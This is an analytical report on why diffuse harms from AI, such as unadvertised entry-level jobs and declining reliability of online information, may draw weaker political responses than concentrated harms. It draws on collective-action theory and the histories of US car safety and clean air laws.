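# Why diffuse harms from AI may draw weaker political responses than concentrated ones

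## What diffuse and concentrated harms are

A concentrated harm from artificial intelligence (AI) falls heavily on a small, identifiable set of people, firms or places, as when an insurer announces that software will replace one of its claims departments. A diffuse harm may add up to as much or more, but it spreads over many people, each of whom loses little or cannot tell that they have lost anything. Examples include jobs that employers stop offering without announcing it and a slow decline in the reliability of what people read online.

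Suppose that two AI systems each do $1 billion of damage. One does concentrated harm, costing 10,000 people $100,000 each, while the other does diffuse harm, costing 100 million people $10 each. Many of the 10,000 will call a lawyer, a reporter or their member of Congress, but almost nobody will give up an afternoon over $10, even if they notice the loss. The claim at issue is that governments likewise do less about diffuse harms from AI than about concentrated harms of similar size.

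The usual reason for expecting this is the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with much at stake organize more easily than large groups with little. But the example also assumes that the 10,000 can see their loss and know who caused it, and actual harms often don't combine all these features.

### Seven dimensions

The word "diffuse" conflates at least seven things: how much each person loses, how many people lose, whether they cluster in one place or occupation, how easily victims, reporters and officials can see the harm (visibility), whether anyone can trace it to a cause and a responsible party (attribution), how fast it arrives, and whether the victims already belong to an organization that can act for them.

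Small losses and unseen losses are easy to confuse because victims do nothing about either. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) distinguishes them in *Beyond the individual*. Smuha's "threshold problem" arises when a person knows about a harm but finds it too small to justify the cost of challenging it. The "knowledge gap problem" arises when AI systems are so opaque that people never learn of the harm or cannot prove what caused it. Someone who loses $10 faces the threshold problem. Someone whose mortgage application was rejected by a biased model may have lost a great deal without knowing there is anything to complain about. Making it cheaper to complain would help the person who lost $10 but not the mortgage applicant.

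Smuha also sorts AI harms by whose interest they damage. A biased facial recognition system can do individual harm to the person it misidentifies, collective harm to people of color as the sum of such cases, and societal harm to everyone's interest in living among equals. Societal harms are mostly diffuse. Collective harms can be diffuse or concentrated, since the same 10,000 victims might live in one city or be strangers spread across fifty states.

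Other researchers classify harms differently. *AI Harmonics* (2025) treats "harm concentration" as a formal measure of how harm is distributed across groups of stakeholders. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, codes the subject most directly harmed as an individual, a group of persons, society, an organization or nature. Harm to every delivery driver in a country and harm to six employees in one office both count as harm to a group, so counting incidents by type is a poor guide to how diffuse the harms are. Coders also record no harm when the material on an incident shows no living entity harmed. This rule is sensible for incidents, but it will miss losses that nobody has noticed.

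Clustering matters because legislators represent places. If the 10,000 victims in the example all live in one congressional district, their representative can hardly ignore them. If they are spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House, each member has only about 23 of them as constituents.

Diffuse harms can be hard to attribute. Smuha describes a problem of "many hands" at three levels: the components of an AI system, the people inside the organization that uses it, and the network of organizations using similar systems. Any of these can leave a harm without a single culprit. A harm may also occur without any violation. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules deal with technical risks, illegal content and individual harm but miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. The market cannot be relied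 on to fill this gap because, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out, organizations that build AI systems do not bear the costs of diffuse societal harms.

Slow onset makes the harm even harder to attribute. Smuha notes that societal harm often appears long after the system that contributed to it was used, and that it usually results from widespread or repeated use rather than a single use.

These dimensions can vary independently. A massive oil leak or a forest fire, Smuha's examples of tangible damage, may affect a whole region and still be impossible to overlook. A surcharge of $3 on every household's electricity bill would be tiny, nearly universal, visible and easy to trace to the utility. A harm can also be severe, confined to few people and hidden. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the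 example of some statistical formulas that overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Patients who never reach the waiting list have no obvious reason to suspect a formula, yet the expert supposes that dozens to hundreds may die each year because of these overestimates.

If a study finds that politicians neglect "diffuse" harms, the reason could be that those harms are invisible or have no culprit, rather than that they affect many people. According to the preprint *Beyond Remediation*, existing AI governance is strongest on harms that officials can detect, bound, attribute and largely repair afterwards. A harm to millions of people could have all four properties.

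Programs that help workers adjust to economic change usually address losses that are significant, concentrated and persistent, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from the US research organization Equitable Growth. Significant losses are substantial ones, such as unemployment or a sharp fall in income, and persistent losses outlast a brief transition. Concentrated losses fall on a discrete population identifiable by industry, occupation or place, so the victims need not live near one another.

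Such programs also respond to people losing something they had, which Equitable Growth distinguishes from never having had the chance. They are poorly suited to a graduate who would have been hired without AI. The loss may be significant and may persist for years, but no one can identify that graduate, and there was no job to lose. People who are easy to identify are not necessarily powerful either. Equitable Growth observes that losing their jobs may leave workers poorly placed to organize.

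### The stages of a political response

A political response can involve several stages. Governments can discuss a harm in speeches, hearings and reports, propose measures against it, enact a law, enforce or fund that law, and deliver help to the people harmed. A harm can receive a strong response at one stage and none at the next. The US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers displaced by imports, in 1962, but officials did not approve a single application until November 1969.

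Much of the evidence on AI concerns the early stages of the political response. For instance, in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents, some enacted and some only proposed. They therefore say their results measure the attention that documents give to risks, and warn that general laws outside their sample may already cover a risk that the documents barely mention.

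Specific victims and culprits seem to matter when policy moves from describing harm to remedying it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examined a set of AI policy documents, including a government roadmap. In its background on societal harms, the roadmap reports victims' complaints and losses and says children and the elderly are harmed most. When it discusses AI in decisions about public benefits, it describes a risk to the "integrity" of the process but names no victim or wrongdoer. The study found no instrument in effect that would give a claimant an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role or to have its error corrected. The study covers only one set of documents, and vague wording may reflect thin evidence of harm as much as politics.

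### What "underweighted" means

A smaller response to diffuse harms would prove little if diffuse harms were smaller. To call a harm underweighted is to say that it gets less political response than its expected size would warrant, compared with other harms. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size if it happens. Write *E* for that product and *R* for the response at some stage, measured in bills, dollars or enforcement cases. A diffuse harm is then underweighted if

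*R*(diffuse) / *E*(diffuse) < *R*(concentrated) / *E*(concentrated).

The international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by their likelihood-weighted impact and allotting effort in proportion to expected harm, as Saeri and colleagues note. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried something similar in the 1980s, when its administrator asked 75 staff members to compare 31 environmental problems. According to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, they reported in 1987 that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks." The staff rated indoor air pollution and global warming as relatively high risks. Polls cited in the same report found low public concern about both, and high concern about chemical waste and accidents at chemical plants, according to the newsletter RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News. EPA's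 1990 report *Reducing Risk* defended the general method on the ground that risk lets people compare very different problems in common terms.

The EPA pattern fits the claim about diffuse harms, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems. The 1987 report cautioned that some problems may have been low-risk because the agency was paying attention to them. Comparing this year's laws with this year's remaining harm raises the same difficulty, since the laws may already have reduced the harm.

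The nearest thing to a benchmark for AI harms is a survey by Saeri and colleagues. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks, each rating severity only in areas they knew. The scale for financial loss ignores how many people share the loss. Any loss between $100 million and $10 billion counts as "severe", so both of the billion-dollar harms above would get the same score. By the experts' estimates, diffuse harms are substantial. On the five-point scale, they gave false or misleading information a mean severity of 3.44, close to the 3.49 they gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities. They put the chance that inequality and unemployment from AI would reach catastrophic scale by 2030 at 11%, even with pragmatic measures against it.

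Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than most. If they overrate every risk to a similar degree, the comparison between risks still holds. But the severity thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic change, which would lead respondents to underrate diffuse harms relative to concentrated ones. Comparing laws with the estimates would then understate any neglect of diffuse harms. The survey also didn't cover how far governments can reduce each risk, and a government that spends little on a harm it doesn't know how to prevent is not obviously underweighting it.

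Money is also an imperfect common measure because losing $100,000 can force a family out of its home, while losing $10 does not. Economists often allow for this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. If everyone in the example starts with $150,000, the concentrated billion then does about 1.6 times as much damage to well-being as the diffuse billion. A government could therefore respond 1.6 times as strongly to the concentrated loss without underweighting the diffuse one, but a response ten times as strong would need another explanation.

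### Five AI harms compared

Intimate deepfakes are sexual images of real people made with AI without their consent. Data centers are buildings that house the computers that run AI. The table compares these two sources of harm with three others. The entries are rough, and several would change depending on local facts.

| | Intimate deepfake | Data center next door | Layoff blamed on AI | Entry-level job never advertised | Less reliable online information |
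|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss per person** | Severe | Varies with distance | Large | Possibly large | Usually small |
| **People affected** | One or a few per case | A neighborhood or town | Dozens to thousands per employer | Unknown, possibly very many | Almost everyone online |
| **Clustering** | Weak | Strong, by place | Strong, by employer | By age and occupation | Very weak |
| **Visibility** | High once discovered | High | High | Very low | Low for the overall decline |
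| **Attribution** | A culprit exists, if sometimes anonymous | Clear | Employer clear, AI's role disputed | Very hard | Many hands |
| **Onset** | Sudden | Known in advance | Sudden | Gradual | Gradual |
| **Already organized** | Rarely | Often, through local government | Sometimes, through unions | No | No |

Only the harm in the last column is diffuse on every row. Deepfake victims are scattered and mostly unorganized, which by Olson's reasoning should make political action harder for them, but each has suffered a serious and recognizable wrong. The data center has a known location and owner, and its neighbors share a town council.

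The two columns on jobs are the most useful to compare, because the technology and even the loss per person may be much the same in both. Layoffs leave a public record. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced US job cuts every month, and Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the figure for November 2026 at 75,321, broken down by industry and state, with 15,790 in Ohio alone. Employers blamed AI for 28% of the cuts, or roughly 21,000 jobs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That doesn't prove AI caused them, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) casts doubt on employers' explanations after comparing them with labor data. Still, a reporter can name the company and interview the people who lost their jobs.

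When a manager decides not to open a vacancy, there is no announcement to count and no one to interview. Statisticians may later find that fewer young people are getting hired, but they will have to separate AI's effect from that of interest rates or a weak economy, and they will not be able to tell any particular applicant that AI was the reason. If politicians respond to layoffs but not to missing vacancies, visibility and attribution are the most likely explanations. Comparing data centers with online information could not isolate a cause in this way, because the two differ on every row of the table.

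## Why theory expects diffuse harms to lose, and where it does not

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because whatever the group wins goes to every member, including those who did nothing. According to Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, this challenged a foundation of democratic thought, the belief that groups tend to form whenever their members would jointly benefit. Olson also worked out when a member of a group would act anyway.

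### Olson's condition

Suppose that a political campaign would prevent a harm. Write *V_g* for what the whole group of victims would gain, *V_i* for what one member would gain, and *C* for the cost of the campaign. The member's share of the group's gain is *F_i* = *V_i* / *V_g*. A self-interested member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if *V_i* > *C*. Dividing both sides by *V_g* gives Olson's condition:

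*F_i* > *C* / *V_g*.

Suppose a $5 million campaign is certain to prevent a $1 billion harm, so *C* / *V_g* is 0.5%. If the harm falls on 100 firms that lose $10 million each, each firm's share is 1% and the condition holds. Any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $5 million ahead. If the harm instead falls on 100 million people who lose $10 each, each person's share is 500,000 times too small to meet the condition, because anyone who paid for the campaign alone would spend $5 million to save $10.

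If the 100 million people split the cost of the campaign evenly, each would pay only five cents. But someone who keeps the nickel will still save $10 if the others pay, and one missing nickel won't make the campaign fail. Economists call this free riding. It creates a collective action problem, in which a group would gain from acting together but each member gains more by leaving the effort to others.

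A subgroup may still come out ahead even if it alone pays for a benefit that goes to everybody, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out. None of the 10,000 people who lose $100,000 each would pay $5 million alone, so even this concentrated harm fails Olson's condition, but any 51 of them could split the bill and profit. The people losing $10 would need more than 500,000 contributors. It is much easier to find 51 people and to notice if one of them stops paying. *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review* (Elhauge, 1991) likewise attributes the political weakness of large, diffuse majorities to their difficulty in policing free riders.

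The number of victims matters less here than it may seem. The firms do better than the 100 million people because each firm has more at stake, and a firm would still pay for its campaign if it also helped another million firms. Having more victims hurts in this example only because each one's share of the fixed billion dollars is smaller. *Paradox of Group Size*, by the sociologists Oliver and Marwell, traces the dispute over Olson's claim to "jointness of supply", meaning how far a benefit can reach more people without costing more. Laws often have high jointness of supply, since lobbying for a ban on some kind of fraud may cost about the same whether the ban protects one million people or ten million.

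Someone may therefore pay to fight a diffuse harm if a few of its victims lose heavily. If unreliable online information cost one news publisher $20 million, the publisher would gain by paying for the $5 million campaign, and millions of readers would benefit without paying. In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". But campaigns often fail, and if this one had less than an even chance of success, none of the 100 firms would pay for it alone either.

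Real people in large groups sometimes contribute to a shared good, although theory predicts that self-interested members will contribute nothing. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which large groups, of up to 100 people, provided a shared good much as small ones did, even when one person's contribution made almost no difference. *Group Size and Collective Action* found that among 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas, medium-sized villages monitored their community forests better than small or large ones. But these groups had advantages that a hundred million strangers who lose $10 each do not have. The experimenters brought their subjects together and told them what they stood to gain, and the villagers could see their forest.

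### Selective incentives

Large organizations do exist, and Olson's explanation is that they use selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or punish people who don't. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organizations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies pay to farmers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, referrals, certification and insurance, so a lawyer may join for the insurance and also end up paying for lobbying.

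These devices favor people who already have a job or a profession. The unemployed can't make membership in their organization a condition of employment, and they don't gather every morning at a workplace. Olson adds that people who would profit from entering a closed profession almost always lack selective incentives too. A graduate whom a law firm would have hired if not for AI is in this position, while the firm's partners have a bar association. If professions seek protection from AI, they may well protect only their current members.

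### Regulation that favors the regulated

Victims also face opponents who benefit from the harm. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes the economist Vilfredo Pareto on a measure that costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one person a thousand francs. The one person will fight hard for it and the thousand will resist weakly, so the measure will probably pass.

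In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler (1971) applied similar reasoning to government agencies. An industry can gain a lot from rules that keep out competitors or hold up prices, while each customer loses little. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*).

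Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, made the prediction less extreme. Peltzman's regulator wants political support from both producers, who like profits, and consumers, who like low prices. Suppose production costs nothing and consumers buy 20 million units minus one million for every dollar of the price. The industry's profit peaks at $100 million when the price is $10. Cutting the price to $9 costs the industry only $1 million, because profits change little near their peak, but gains consumers $10.5 million. Even a regulator who cared ten times as much about a producer's dollar as about a consumer's would cut the price. Peltzman's reasoning implies that a diffuse group will often get less than a concentrated one, but usually more than nothing.

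The record seems closer to Peltzman's version than to Stigler's. The scholars Moss and Carpenter describe industry's capture of regulators as neither absolute nor one-dimensional. They say the facts have become harder to reconcile with the old view that powerful firms inevitably buy or influence regulators and always defeat the public interest, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation.

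Dickinson applies Olson and Stigler to AI and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. His remedy is to write few new rules and rely on the common law, the principles judges have developed for deciding disputes over injuries and contracts. But small losses discourage lawsuits much as they discourage political campaigns. Someone who has lost $10 won't sue unless a lawyer can combine thousands of claims. Even if Dickinson is right about legislatures, courts may do no better at protecting people from small losses.

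### Who pays for the remedy

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson set out a table that sorts policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. For a policy against an AI harm, the benefits go to the people who would otherwise suffer, and the costs fall on whoever pays for the remedy. The AI examples below are this report's illustrations, not Wilson's.

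| | **A few pay** | **Many pay** |
|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | *Interest-group politics:* AI developers must pay large publishers for using their books | *Client politics:* taxpayers fund retraining for workers laid off from one plant |
| **Many benefit** | *Entrepreneurial politics:* AI developers must pay for safety tests before releasing their most advanced models | *Majoritarian politics:* taxpayers fund longer unemployment benefits for everyone |

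In interest-group politics, organized groups fight on both sides. In client politics, a small group lobbies for a benefit, and the people who bear the burden barely notice. In majoritarian politics, nobody has a strong reason to organize, so the outcome depends more on general opinion. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest case for reformers, because the few who would lose have strong reason to resist and the many who would benefit have little reason to help. Such policies usually need an advocate, perhaps an activist or an ambitious legislator, who can mobilize support, as happened with car safety and clean air.

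Safety rules for the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems fit this last description. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a small number of firms build these systems. By Olson's reasoning, those firms should find it easy to organize against expensive rules. Ball is more hopeful, concluding that the government can keep track of a few firms without massively expanding its capacity. Concentration may therefore make a rule harder to pass but easier to enforce.

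Ball's own proposal could reduce the firms' opposition by giving them a reason to accept oversight. Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. But future victims of misuse would bear some of the cost, because they would lose a chance to sue those developers. They don't know who they are yet, so they are poorly placed to object.

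The same harm can fall into different categories depending on the remedy. Suppose a government wants to subsidize hiring young workers who have lost opportunities to AI. If it funds the subsidy by taxing a handful of AI developers, it can expect organized resistance. If it uses general income tax, the cost falls on a much larger but less organized group. A failure to pass the tax on developers would therefore be weak evidence that the public ignores job openings that never appear. Similarly, a ban on intimate deepfakes may pass easily both because the victims are identifiable and because few organized groups will openly defend making them. Comparing how governments respond to two harms can be misleading without considering who would bear the burden of each remedy.

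### Not knowing who will lose

In his table, Wilson assumes that people know whether a policy will help or hurt them. In *Resistance to Reform*, Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991) showed that, even without any lobbying, a majority may reject a change that would benefit a majority, because some of the people who would gain don't know that they would.

Suppose that 100 workers vote on a law to speed up the adoption of AI, and everyone knows that 60 workers would gain $5,000 each and 40 would lose $5,000 each. Forty of the winners know that they would gain. The other 60 workers know only that 20 of them would gain and 40 would lose, so each expects to lose $1,667 on average. All 60 vote no, and the law fails by 60 votes to 40, even though it would have made the workers $100,000 better off in total. If the government had imposed the law anyway, the 60 winners would have voted to keep it.

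But employers usually adopt AI without a vote, so any vote by workers is more likely to be on whether to stop them. With the same numbers, 60 workers would vote for protection from AI, including 20 who would have gained from AI. In this case, uncertainty strengthens the demand for protection.

Other numbers give a different result. Suppose 100 workers each earn $50,000, and AI will raise the pay of 90 of them to $55,000 and cut the pay of the other ten to $20,000. Nobody knows who the ten are. Average pay rises to $51,500, so workers who care only about the average will oppose protection. The ten will want protection once they find out who they are, but they will be a small minority.

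Workers who dislike risk may see this differently. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, each worker would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed income of about $49,700, slightly less than the $50,000 they already have. All 100 would then prefer to stop AI. But if an insurance scheme guaranteed everyone $51,500, all 100 would welcome AI. Uncertainty about who will lose a job can therefore raise or lower demand for protection, depending on what workers expect and how much they dislike risk. It also gives anyone who dislikes risk a reason to want insurance.

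But once 90 workers learn that their jobs are safe, the insurance costs each of them $3,500 a year and gives them nothing in return. If a government waits until it can identify the losers, it will know whom to help, but by then the winners may no longer want to pay.

This reasoning also depends on people knowing the odds. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, everyone knows how many people will gain and how many will lose. Nobody has such figures for AI, and workers who feel sure of keeping their jobs won't want insurance even if they are wrong. People who do want insurance may not lobby for it, although they can support it as voters without joining a group.

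### When larger groups win

Esteban and Ray argue that each additional unit of effort is usually harder for a person to give than the last, contrary to Olson's assumption that every unit is equally hard. Someone who has already spent ten hours on a campaign will find an eleventh harder to spare, whereas someone who has done nothing can probably spare a few minutes. This helps large groups because they have more people with a few minutes to spare.

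In their model, groups compete for different outcomes, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each person decides how much effort to make, taking everyone else's effort as given. The result depends on α, the percentage by which the cost of an additional unit of effort rises when a person's effort rises by 1%. If α is 0, each additional unit has the same cost, as in Olson's argument. If α is 1, doubling a person's effort doubles the cost of the next unit.

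Suppose that the 100 firms and the 100 million people compete for the same $1 billion, which the winning side will divide equally among its members. Write *N_L* and *N_S* for the sizes of the larger and smaller groups. For two groups and a constant α, Esteban and Ray's equations imply that

odds in favor of the larger group = (*N_L* / *N_S*)^((α − 1)/(α + 1)).

There are a million times as many people as firms. The odds against the people are a million to one if α is 0 and 100 to one if α is 0.5. The contest is even if α is 1, and the people are favored by 100 to one if α is 2. Even then, they free ride and each of them does far less than each firm, but their numbers more than make up for it.

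The larger group does better still if its members don't have to divide what they win. A $1 billion compensation fund gives each victim less as the number of victims grows, but reliable news isn't used up as more people read it. In the model, a larger group has the advantage if more than a fraction 1 − α of what each member gains doesn't have to be divided (more than half, if α is 0.5). This is encouraging for campaigns about the reliability of online information, since almost none of the benefit would have to be divided.

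However, the model assumes that the first bit of effort is no burden, and this matters a lot when people have only $10 at stake. Suppose that each side has raised $5 million and the contest is even. One more dollar from one of the 100 million people would raise the group's chance of winning by 0.000005 percentage points, which is worth half a millionth of a dollar to the donor. Self-interested people therefore won't fund this campaign. The group could win only through actions that people enjoy or don't mind taking, such as signing a petition.

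Esteban and Ray expect groups that contribute time to be broader than groups that contribute money. They predict large groups in fights over welfare or job training, and narrow lobbies in fights over tariffs or tax cuts for the rich. The internet may help the larger groups. In Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), the activist David Bollier argues that barriers to communication and coordination have virtually disappeared online. That makes the first bit of effort easier, as the model requires. But a million clicks may not influence a legislator as much as a well-funded lobby does.

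### How weak interests win through legitimacy

Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, argues that the main difficulty for diffuse groups is legitimacy, not organization. To win, they have to convince legislators that their aims are more legitimate than industry's. They do this through "legitimacy coalitions" of activists, companies and regulators, which unite around a story about the public interest, such as widening access to a product or protecting people from harm.

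Ferrant (2021), in a review of *Strength in Numbers*, describes the book's comparison of small shopkeepers and big retail chains in France and Germany. The shopkeepers in both countries were numerous, scattered and disorganized, while the chains were a concentrated group. The German shopkeepers still won limits on opening hours and store sizes. They appealed to family values, quality of life and lively town centers, and each theme attracted a different political party. In France the chains did better, by presenting themselves as defenders of consumers who wanted low prices and convenient hours.

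The writer Jonathan Rauch, whom Resilience quotes, finds four reasons in Trumbull's book why diffuse groups can win. The public tends to trust them because they seem less self-interested. Some people act out of ideology rather than for money. Politicians and officials can take up a cause before anyone organizes for it, as Franklin Roosevelt did by starting a federal pension program before retirees thought of themselves as a group. Diffuse groups can also ally with concentrated ones, as consumers do when they side with exporters against trade barriers. Readers who want reliable information might find such allies among news publishers. It is harder to think of an industry that would speak for graduates nobody hired, although universities might.

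These cases show that weak groups can win, but not how often they do. The German shopkeepers are also an imperfect example of a diffuse interest. They were numerous and scattered, but each had a livelihood at stake, a much stronger reason to act than a $10 loss. The French chains show that concentrated industries can claim legitimacy too. AI companies could say that strict rules would deprive ordinary people of cheap tutoring or medical advice.

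In a review of Trumbull's book, the political scientist Munger (2013) agrees that diffuse interests win more often than a naive version of Stigler's theory would predict. But Munger says Trumbull misdescribes Olson, who never claimed that large groups cannot form. Olson asked why so many of them do, and pointed to selective incentives, ideology and social connections. On this reading, Trumbull's coalitions partly answer Olson's question. Ferrant similarly finds the cases valuable but thinks the book exaggerates its originality.

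Olson's pessimism is most justified when acting takes real money or time, each victim has little at stake, and no badly harmed party or existing organization can provide the money or time. Having many victims is more likely to help when acting takes almost no money or time and the remedy benefits all of them at once. Trumbull's route requires allies and a story that officials find convincing. Millions of people who dislike a new AI feature on their phones could complain within seconds, and a competitor might take their side. A graduate who would have been hired without AI could sign a petition just as quickly, but would first have to know that AI was the reason they weren't hired.

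## Diffuse harms that governments did regulate

Within about five years of Olson's book, the US Congress passed strict laws on car safety and air pollution. Both problems threatened almost everyone, and fixing them would cost some of the country's largest companies a great deal. Wilson called this combination entrepreneurial politics. No senator voted against either law. But both laws came long after people knew about the harm, and rules on lead in gasoline took even longer.

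### Car safety

Motor vehicle accidents killed 1.5 million Americans between 1900 and 1964 and another 49,000 in 1965, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). The risk was diffuse, since about one American in 4,000 died on the roads in 1965 and nobody knew in advance who would. The federal government had already issued safety rules for trains, planes and ships, which can kill dozens of people in one accident, but it left car safety to the states. More than half the states had no vehicle inspection laws.

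Most crashes also seemed to have a culprit already. Carmakers blamed drivers and bad roads, and Weingroff (2021) recalls in *A Moment in Time* that safety advocates often spoke of "the nut behind the wheel." Some researchers instead asked why people died in crashes. In a 1970 account from AAAM (2021), an automotive medicine association, the physician William Haddon credited the researcher Hugh De Haven with the idea that it might be possible to prevent deaths even in unpreventable crashes. Later experiments confirmed that the human body, "if properly packaged," could survive most of the impacts then killing people on highways.

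Carmakers knew some ways to protect passengers in a crash. Ford advertised a car with many safety features in 1956, but it sold poorly, and the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches. In 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, and a young lawyer named Ralph Nader each published an article arguing that carmakers could build safer cars but weren't doing it. Congress did not act until 1966.

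Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, and Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. It sold modestly until reporters revealed that General Motors (GM) had hired private detectives to find information that would discredit Nader. When two men followed Nader into a Senate office building, a member of Ribicoff's staff told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." GM's chief executive apologized at a televised hearing in March 1966, and according to Pop History Dig, Nader appeared on all three network news programs that evening. Unlike the 49,000 deaths, the scandal had a named victim and a named culprit, although the offense was harassment and didn't involve a crash.

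The scandal probably affected how strong the law was more than whether it passed. The hearings began eight months before the book came out, and President Lyndon Johnson proposed a bill a week before GM admitted to the investigation. Ribicoff complained that Johnson's bill would merely allow the government to set safety standards, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The final *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the government to issue the first standards by January 1967 and revised ones a year later. The act defined safety as protection from "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of injury when accidents happened, which made De Haven's idea part of federal law. Manufacturers had to tell buyers about defects and faced fines of up to $1,000 per violation, capped at $400,000 for a related series.

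In the first decade of federal oversight, traffic deaths fell from about 5.5 to 3.2 per 100 million miles traveled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016). It is hard to know how much of this decline the law caused. The rate was 18 in 1925, according to the CDC, so it had already fallen by more than two-thirds without federal vehicle standards, though it rose in the five years before the act. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* points out that the safety agency's own research suggests much of the later decline would have happened anyway.

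Mashaw and Harfst also describe the agency's setbacks after its unanimous start. It lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. In 1974, new cars came with an "ignition interlock" that kept the engine from starting until people buckled their seat belts. Advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but motorists hated them and bombarded Congress with complaints. Congress promptly banned the device, along with any seat belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

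The motorists were as numerous and scattered as any group in Olson's theory, and each suffered only a small annoyance. But they noticed it whenever they started their cars, and they knew who was responsible. The people whom interlocks would have saved could not know that they would benefit. Congress responded quickly to a small loss spread over millions of people, which suggests that whether people notice a harm and know who caused it can matter more than how many people it affects or how much each of them loses.

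The agency turned from setting standards to recalling defective cars. A recall deals with a known fault in particular cars, while a standard protects people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The agency, created to reduce a diffuse harm, thus ended up putting much of its effort into the most easily attributed part of it. Yet a later federal survey attributed only 2.4% of crashes to vehicle failure. Mashaw and Harfst explain the shift mainly by American legal culture, which accepts remedies for specific failures more readily than broad rules imposed in advance.

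### Air pollution

Air pollution affects everyone who breathes, and doctors can rarely trace one patient's illness to one smokestack. City dwellers could easily see the smoke, but according to the American Lung Association, they tended to take it as a sign of prosperity and clear skies as a sign of unemployment. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Breathing Easier Because of the Clean Air Act*, the federal government opened an Office of Air Pollution in 1910 and closed it a few years later, which delighted factory owners.

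In October 1948, a layer of warm air trapped industrial smoke over the town of Donora, Pennsylvania, for five days. The smog killed 20 people and sickened about 6,000, more than 40% of the town, according to Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016). Air pollution usually causes diffuse harm, but here the harm was concentrated in one town over a few days. Donora was a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible one that moves a problem up the political agenda.

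Even so, Congress took seven years to pass its first air pollution law, which was two pages long and dealt mainly with research and help for willing states. *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, describes how three more laws, in 1963, 1965 and 1967, gradually added federal powers but left the states largely in charge. The environment was hardly an issue in the 1968 presidential election.

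That changed within two years. An oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969 drew attention to pollution in general, though it had nothing to do with air. Nearly one in ten Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. President Richard Nixon also faced a likely rival in Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading advocate of pollution laws in Congress. Nixon told an adviser not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, but wanted a credible program of his own. Some scholars cited by Daniels and colleagues think this competition produced a stricter law than either man wanted. According to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020), Nixon considered a veto because of Muskie's tough requirements for carmakers, until aides advised him to sign the bill and seek changes later.

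Public support was strong by the time anyone measured it in detail. In a May 1971 poll for the White House, 79% of respondents called air and water pollution "very important", and 45% wanted polluting plants shut even if many of their neighbors lost their jobs. But Nixon had signed the act five months earlier, so the poll cannot show how much of this support resulted from the politicians' campaign and how much already existed.

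Carmakers entered the debate over the 1970 Clean Air Act with a damaged reputation. In September 1969 they had settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution controls. Only one House member voted against the act, according to National Geographic. The act required national air quality standards based solely on public health and welfare, according to the law review note *Federal Clean Air Policy*. States had to write plans for meeting the standards. The act also set deadlines and let citizens sue to enforce it, so a few determined people could act for everyone else. US air pollution has since fallen by about 70%.

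Ahlers (2015) argues in *Origins of the Clean Air Act* that the act grew gradually out of the laws of 1955 to 1967, and disputes the importance of the events of 1970. The earlier laws help explain how Congress could write such an ambitious statute so quickly, but they explain less well why a president who worried about the cost to industry signed it.

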